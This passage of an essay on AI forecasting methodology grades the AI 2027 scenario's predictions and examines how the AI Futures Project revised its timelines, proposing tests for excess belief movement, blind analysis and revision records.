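Ten questions are also very few. Someone whose 80% and 20% estimates were perfectly calibrated would have a 12% chance of getting at least four outcomes they had thought unlikely, if the questions were independent, and would then score worse than a person who answered 50% to everything. Forecasts of rare events are even harder to test. Cotra gave near-full automation of AI research a 10% chance by the end of 2026. If it doesn't happen, she scores 0.01 on that question and a sceptic who said 1% scores 0.0001, a difference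 too small to notice among the scores for the other answers.

Overall, she judged that AIs were reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The timing of the review probably exaggerated this slightly. She reviewed her predictions because a run of mathematical results seemed to have overturned one of them, and a review prompted by a surprise is more likely to find fast progress than one done on a fixed date. She also noted that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AIs. Partly for that reason, she didn't automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme events.

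### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 contained enough dated numerical predictions for its authors to grade it in early 2026. For each quantity, they estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario. They summarised overall progress in 2025 as about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than the scenario predicted for its leading company.

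The time horizon received two grades. It grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken line on the scenario's website. The model was the intended forecast, but most readers saw the line. Registering one of them in advance as the official forecast would have removed the need to choose between the two grades.

How the results were averaged made a large difference. The next table assumes that the scenario's takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication, and that the pace stays constant.

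| Way of averaging | Pace | Takeoff begins |
|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest figure | 58% | April 2028 |
| By category, highest figure | 66% | November 2027 |
| By single prediction, mean | 75% | August 2027 |
| By single prediction, median | 84% | May 2027 |

The same results can therefore move the predicted start of takeoff by 11 months. The authors preferred categories because seven of the 15 single predictions were about compute, and they are more uncertain about what AIs can do with a given amount of compute than about how much compute there will be. That is a good reason, and their choice made the scenario look worse. But they gave the reason after the results were in, and a category average gives a badly measured category as much weight as a well-measured one.

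Uplift was such a category. The blog Second Thoughts argued that the 65% figure obscured the most important result. The scenario depends above all on AI speeding up AI research, and by its authors' own estimate this speedup was progressing at only 17% of the predicted pace. Much of the rest concerned measures such as benchmark scores and data centres.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that most of the shortfall came from a change in their view of the past. After they published AI 2027, a METR study found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down, so they lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.3 to 1.6 over the year, and they now think it ended the year at 1.35. Measured from 1.3, uplift rose by 17% of the predicted amount. If they also now think it began the year at 1.05, it rose by 0.3, as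 predicted.

Both grades are valid, and someone estimating when takeoff will start needs both the level and the rate of AI uplift. The 17% shows that uplift was much lower at the end of 2025 than the scenario assumed, and the 100% in the example would show that it was growing at the expected rate. In reply to another reader, the AI Futures Project said the 17% grade was "arguably" unfairly harsh, but that it had used the harsher starting point anyway. If five equally weighted categories had averaged 65%, changing the uplift grade from 17% to 100% would have raised the average to about 82%.

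In August 2026 the project revised its assessment to roughly 70–90%, depending on the choice of metrics and averaging method. Some of the increase came from events. Lifland told readers of Second Thoughts that revenue had pulled further ahead of the scenario and that company valuations, which he and his colleagues had graded at 44%, were now about on trend. But the project had also changed the set of predictions it graded. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025 because those were old, left out a prediction about Chinese compute for lack of data, and graded uplift inside AI companies separately from uplift with public models.

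Dropping the benchmark predictions probably raised the average, since SWE-bench Verified had been one of the worst results. Dropping the compute predictions may have lowered it, because most of those had been on schedule. There is no sign that the authors made these changes to improve the grade, and dropping predictions whose dates have passed makes sense for measuring the current pace. But because the list changed, the move from 65% to 70–90% does not show that progress accelerated by that much. Measuring the acceleration would require grading the old list again with the new data, or applying the new list to the end of 2025.

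Their largest error was on public interest in AI, and they also wondered whether they had chosen the wrong measure of it. AI seemed much more prominent than a year before, but the survey they had named showed no change. They kept the bad grade and published their doubts beside it.

The written parts of the scenario were harder to grade. The authors judged most of them on pace, but one reader pointed out that the scenario had companies updating their models "frequently" without specifying how often. Another, commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, objected that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. Some of the correct predictions were also easy to make. The authors admitted that one long passage, about how companies train AIs to follow a written specification, was already true when they published it.

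A high grade for 2025 would support the rest of the scenario only if skeptics had expected something different for that year. The blog Second Thoughts argues that they mostly hadn't, since people who expect explosive progress and people who expect something more complicated make similar predictions for the period before "strong AGI" arrives. Lifland replied that evidence would appear before then, but that people would have to look for it carefully. Even so, according to the grading post, probably no one would be able to say with much confidence by the end of 2026 whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

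## Revising parameters after publication

Kokotajlo and Lifland have revised their forecasts repeatedly since AI 2027 came out in April 2025. For about nine months they moved their dates later, and then they moved them earlier again. Readers need a way to tell whether such revisions come from learning or from drifting towards a preferred answer.

### The medians from April 2025 to August 2026

The longest published series is for AGI, which the two forecasters define as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

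| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |

The scenario's title doesn't match either starting median. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began drafting in January 2024, but he had moved it to 2028 by publication. The authors still thought 2027 was the most likely single year (the mode). The mode can come well before the median when a distribution has a long tail of late dates.

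In early 2026, several newspapers compared that mode with the new model's output and reported a long delay. The output came from Lifland's parameters, which the model's website displayed by default, and some of the newspapers mistook it for Kokotajlo's view. With Lifland's median parameters, the new model forecast a superhuman coder in December 2031, nearly five years after the start of 2027. Kokotajlo's AGI median had moved by about two and a half years.

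Mixing up milestones can also hide a change in a forecast. Lifland's median was 2030 for a superhuman coder in April 2025 and mid-2030 for an Automated Coder a year later. An Automated Coder is a somewhat easier milestone, so he would presumably have dated it before 2030 in the first forecast. His AGI median was also still about two years later than at the start. In 2025 he had allowed one year between a superhuman coder and AGI, and by April 2026 he allowed about three years between an Automated Coder and AGI.

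### What moved the dates

The AI Futures Project has broken down one of the large revisions. With Lifland's median parameters and superexponential growth, the old model's forecast for a superhuman coder was January 2027, about five years earlier than the new model's. The sizes in the table below are the project's, but the labels in the last column are debatable.

| Change | Delay | Kind of change |
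|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizons grew more slowly than the old parameters predicted | 0.6 years | New data |
| Other parameter estimates | 0.4 years | Changed judgement |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year | Changed judgement |
| AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding | 2 years | New structure and a bug fix |
| Research also needs compute for experiments | 1 year | New structure |

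The two-year entry arose because the old model left out diminishing returns to software research and overestimated how much AIs short of a superhuman coder would help researchers. The interpolation bug described earlier explains half of the overestimate. The post doesn't divide the two years between the two causes, so the bug could have accounted for anything up to a year.

Slower measured progress therefore accounts for only 0.6 of the five years, and that figure leaves out Claude Opus 4.5's strong result on the 50% horizon because the model uses only 80% horizons. Anyone who read the revision as evidence that AI had slowed down was mostly wrong. Other forecasters should update on data they hadn't seen, but on a bug fix only if they had relied on the faulty model.

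The later revisions had a different mix of causes. In April 2026 the main causes were METR's faster trend and Kokotajlo's lower threshold for an Automated Coder. In August the project added uplift and revenue as anchors, which changed the structure greatly but barely moved the medians.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made a much bigger revision in November, forecasting that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. At that milestone, a company would rather use only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had given the milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

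New data prompted the revision. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not be surprising, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The forecasters published five days after METR did and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

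Other company data, however, suggest slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time. Between June and October, that length grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

### Why revisions should not be predictable

If a forecaster expects next month's evidence to raise their probability, they should raise it now. Suppose they say 30% but think next month's report is equally likely to leave them at 30% or move them to 50%. Their probability today should be 40%. In general, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold next month, weighted by how likely each is.

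Kokotajlo came close to breaking this rule in December 2025. He wrote that he had private information pointing towards somewhat shorter timelines, that he would return to it in "a month or three", and that he expected to move his forecast earlier when he did. In April he moved his Automated Coder median about a year and a half earlier. Most of the project's stated reasons were public, but it also gave a little weight to what researchers at AI companies were saying in private. Announcing the expected change was better than hiding it, since readers could allow for it, but expecting a change in one direction meant that the December median wasn't quite his best guess.

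The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, made the same complaint about many of the revisions in November. He thought they were in the right direction but months late, and asked what anyone had expected METR to find inside Anthropic. Forecasters who had expected METR to confirm what the companies were already saying should have revised their forecasts before the report, but those who had thought the companies were exaggerating were right to wait.

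The average of a forecaster's possible future estimates should equal the current estimate, but a revision in one direction can still be more likely than a revision in the other. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, whatever has happened before. The median is always about seven years away, so it moves a year later with every year that passes without AGI. The expected date starts at year 10. After one year, there is a 90% chance that it has moved to year 11 and a 10% chance that AGI arrived in year 1. The average is still 10, since 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 = 10. Forecasters can therefore expect their medians to move later in years without AGI, even if they have made no mistake.

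This can't explain the years before AI 2027, when Lifland's AGI median went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031. All five revisions moved the date earlier. If each had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction one time in 16, so this is weak evidence that he was updating too slowly. In 2021 he had deliberately discounted short timelines because he thought the field attracted people who believed in them, and he may have spent the next few years undoing that discount.

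### A test for excess movement

Someone who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be getting closer to certainty. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this into a test for forecasts of a yes-or-no event. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in the probability p, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a forecaster who updates correctly,

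expected sum of squared changes = expected fall in p(1 − p)

The proof takes only a few lines. When the probability goes from p to q, the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

If a forecaster's revisions aren't predictable, q equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. Its sum over any number of revisions also averages zero.

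Suppose a forecaster gives an Automated Coder by the end of 2028 a probability of 20%, then 40%, 15% and 45%.

| Revision | Squared change | Fall in p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 0.0400 | −0.0800 |
| 40% to 15% | 0.0625 | 0.1125 |
| 15% to 45% | 0.0900 | −0.1200 |
| Total | 0.1925 | −0.0875 |

The forecast has moved a lot, and the forecaster is less certain than at the start. The excess movement is 0.1925 + 0.0875, or 0.28, while a good forecaster's averages zero.

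An ideal forecaster could produce this sequence, even though it looks bad. Suppose the first piece of news will move the probability from 20% to either 40% or zero, the second from 40% to either 15% or 100%, and the third from 15% to either 45% or zero. An ideal forecaster's current probability must equal the average of the possible next ones, weighted by their chances, so the moves to 40%, 15% and 45% must have chances of 50%, 71% and 33%. The forecaster would then report this sequence about 12% of the time.

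Augenblick and Rabin's bounds are weak for a single sequence. For a forecast that starts at 20%, total movement would have to exceed about 2.2 to reject the hypothesis of correct updating at the 5% level, and this sequence has less than a tenth of that. They suggest pooling forecasts until total movement reaches at least 3, which would take 16 sequences with as much movement as this one.

With enough data, the test can detect excessive movement in forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who revised their forecasts too much on one question also tended to do so on others.

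Forecasts can also move too little. A forecaster who goes from 50% to 90% in four equal steps has a total movement of 0.04, well below the 0.16 fall in uncertainty, a pattern typical of slow updating. But one such sequence doesn't prove that the forecaster updated too slowly, because small steps in one direction can be correct. For example, if an accident could happen on any day, a person should grow slightly more confident of avoiding it each day that it doesn't happen.

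*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. An AI forecaster with this habit would revise a forecast too much after a single benchmark score and too little after an important development.

None of this can be applied to the table of medians. Augenblick and Rabin show that even large jumps in a series of expected values can't be judged irrational without knowing how uncertain the forecaster was. Running the test would require forecasters to publish the probability of the same fixed event at every update.

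Revised forecasts are comparable with earlier ones only if they predict the same event, and the AI Futures Project has not always kept the event the same. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead specified in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts assume AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Their earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, although some of them had been assuming there would be none. Probabilities from April and August may therefore refer to different events.

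### Hiding the answer while setting parameters

A forecaster can prevent some biased revisions by not seeing the result until the parameters are final. Physicists have done this for years because of a habit that *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes. When a measurement disagrees with the accepted value, experimenters look for a bug, usually find one, and keep fixing bugs until the disagreement goes away. They then stop looking, although bugs that pushed the result towards the accepted value may remain.

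In 2015 the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for other sciences to adopt blind analysis, which physicists already used. As MacCoun explained to Stanford News (2015), a computer holds the true results but shows researchers an altered version until they have made their choices. They can do more analysis after lifting the blind, but must label it "post-blind" so readers know to trust it less.

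The KTeV particle physics experiment used a simple version, which *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes. Its software displayed

hidden value = (1 or −1) × true value + C

The computer picked the sign and the constant C at random and kept them hidden. The physicists could see how stable their result was, but not its value or which way a change had moved it. They uncovered the value a week before announcing it.

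An AI forecaster could ask a colleague to do the same with an arrival date. In the earlier example, the horizon doubles every four months and the milestone is 20 months away. If the secret constant is 17 and the sign is positive, the forecaster sees 37. Doubling the required horizon raises this to 41, so the forecaster learns that the change shifts the date by four months, but not whether the model's result matches their public statements.

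The random sign would add little here, because forecasters know that a higher threshold means a later date. *Considerations in the Interpretation of Cosmological Anomalies* (2014) treats hiding the direction of changes as optional and says calibration data can stay visible. Forecasters could likewise keep checking a model against past horizons while its future dates stay hidden. AI 2027's authors could have found their interpolation bug this way without learning how the fix would change the forecast.

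The AI Futures Project's forecasters tried an informal version of blind analysis in August 2026, with one exception. They acknowledged that they might still have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They did more than most forecasters do, but their method depended on self-control rather than on software like KTeV's.

Software that hides a model's output wouldn't always keep forecasters from knowing it. The simple uplift model has only three parameters, and anyone who can take a logarithm can work out its result in their head. Forecasters revising an old model also roughly remember its previous result. Blinding therefore helps most with a new model that has many parameters.

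Forecasters also need to decide beforehand what they will do when they see the result. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) counts an analysis as fully blind only if the collaboration accepts the result without changing any step. That would be too strict for a forecast, because an absurd date may expose a mistake. MacCoun's rule works better. The forecaster publishes the blind result, then any corrected result, labeled "post-blind" and accompanied by the reason for the change.

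### Adjustments made after seeing the model's output

Most forecasters adjust their model's answer before adopting it. The AI Futures Project publishes "all-things-considered" forecasts, in which each forecaster adjusts the output for whatever the model leaves out. These adjustments are post hoc by design, and they can correct faults in the model. For example, a forecaster can allow for undiscovered bugs, which the model itself can't account for and which the AI 2027 model turned out to have.

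In April 2025 the model's forecast for a superhuman coder was December 2028. Lifland set his own median at 2030, partly because the model might be flawed or missing something. In December 2025 he wrote that he was glad he had, since 2030 now looked more right. But he was judging his earlier forecast by a later one, before the outcome was known. If a Superhuman AI Researcher does arrive in 2027, the model's date will have been closer than his.

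In his next adjustment, he wanted a smaller allowance for unknown mistakes in the new model because he and his colleagues had tested it better. Yet he moved the model's Automated Coder date from late 2030 to mid-2032, again about a year and a half. That shift also covered possible data shortages, and the post gives only the combined figure, so readers can't tell whether the allowance for mistakes shrank.

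Adjustments can also go in opposite directions for different milestones. In January 2026, Lifland's median for an Automated Coder was about 18 months later than the model's. His median for AGI was about 18 months earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out AI's effect on hardware research and the wider economy. Either adjustment alone would give readers the wrong idea of how he regarded the model.

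In August, Halstead adjusted for overconfidence by cutting the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and the chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. One set of beliefs that would justify both cuts is a 20% chance that the model is badly wrong, with probabilities of only 20% and 40% for the two dates if so. Another is a 50% chance that it is badly wrong, with probabilities of 50% and 70% if so. Someone with the first set mostly trusts the model but expects much later dates if it fails, while someone with the second trusts it much less but expects roughly similar dates anyway. They should react very differently to the discovery of a serious bug, but we can't tell from the adjusted probabilities which set Halstead holds.

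An adjustment risks cancelling the model's result. A forecaster who always believed in 2032 can build a model, get 2029 and add three years for unknown factors. In December 2025, by contrast, Kokotajlo noticed that his intuition clashed with the model, decided that his intuition was probably wrong, and mostly went with the model. The project publishes the raw output beside the adjusted forecast, so readers can see whether the forecaster overrode the model or mostly followed it. After enough updates, they can also score both series to see whether the adjustments made the forecasts more accurate.

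### A record for each revision

Forecasters can quickly forget why they revised a forecast. Lifland's median forecast for AGI moved from 2050 to 2038 between July 2022 and January 2024, and two years later he wrote, "I forget exactly why I updated". He also couldn't remember why he moved it to 2035 in mid-2024, though he thought it was partly because he had spent time with people who had shorter timelines.

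Forecasters could prevent most of these problems by recording five entries with each revision. The table gives those entries for two of the 2026 changes. The condition in the last row is invented, because neither forecaster published one.

| Entry | Kokotajlo's threshold for an Automated Coder, April | Halstead's adjustment, August |
|---|---|---|
| Data or model version | METR's Time Horizon 1.1, including Claude Opus 4.6 | The August 2026 model |
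| Old and new value | Three years to one year | 70% to 60% by January 2030 |
| Reason | Opus 4.6 was impressive | The model seemed too confident |
| Effect taken alone | About 9 months earlier | 10 percentage points lower |
| What would reverse it | AIs with 12-hour horizons still need close supervision in large codebases | The model's blind predictions hold up for a year |

A published revision has to state the old value exactly. Lifland's December post put his Automated Coder median at mid-2032, but the AI Futures Project's April update described him as moving from early 2032. Although the difference is only a few months, without an explanation readers can't tell whether he made a small revision in between or somebody rounded the number.

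A parameter's separate effect is the change in the forecast when that parameter is revised and the others keep their old values. In the simple exponential formula, lowering Kokotajlo's threshold brings the milestone forward by 9 months, and shortening his doubling time brings it forward by 19. Both changes together bring it forward by 25 months, less than the sum of 28, because each doubling removed from the threshold saves less time when the doubling time is shorter. Forecasters should also publish the combined effect, or readers will add up the separate ones and get the wrong total.

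The last entry will probably be the hardest for forecasters to write, but it would also do the most to stop them from accepting evidence in only one direction. For the November 2026 revision, one condition could be drawn from METR's own range: if a later estimate put Anthropic's speed-up near 1.3 instead of 2, the forecasters should move much of the way back towards their August dates.
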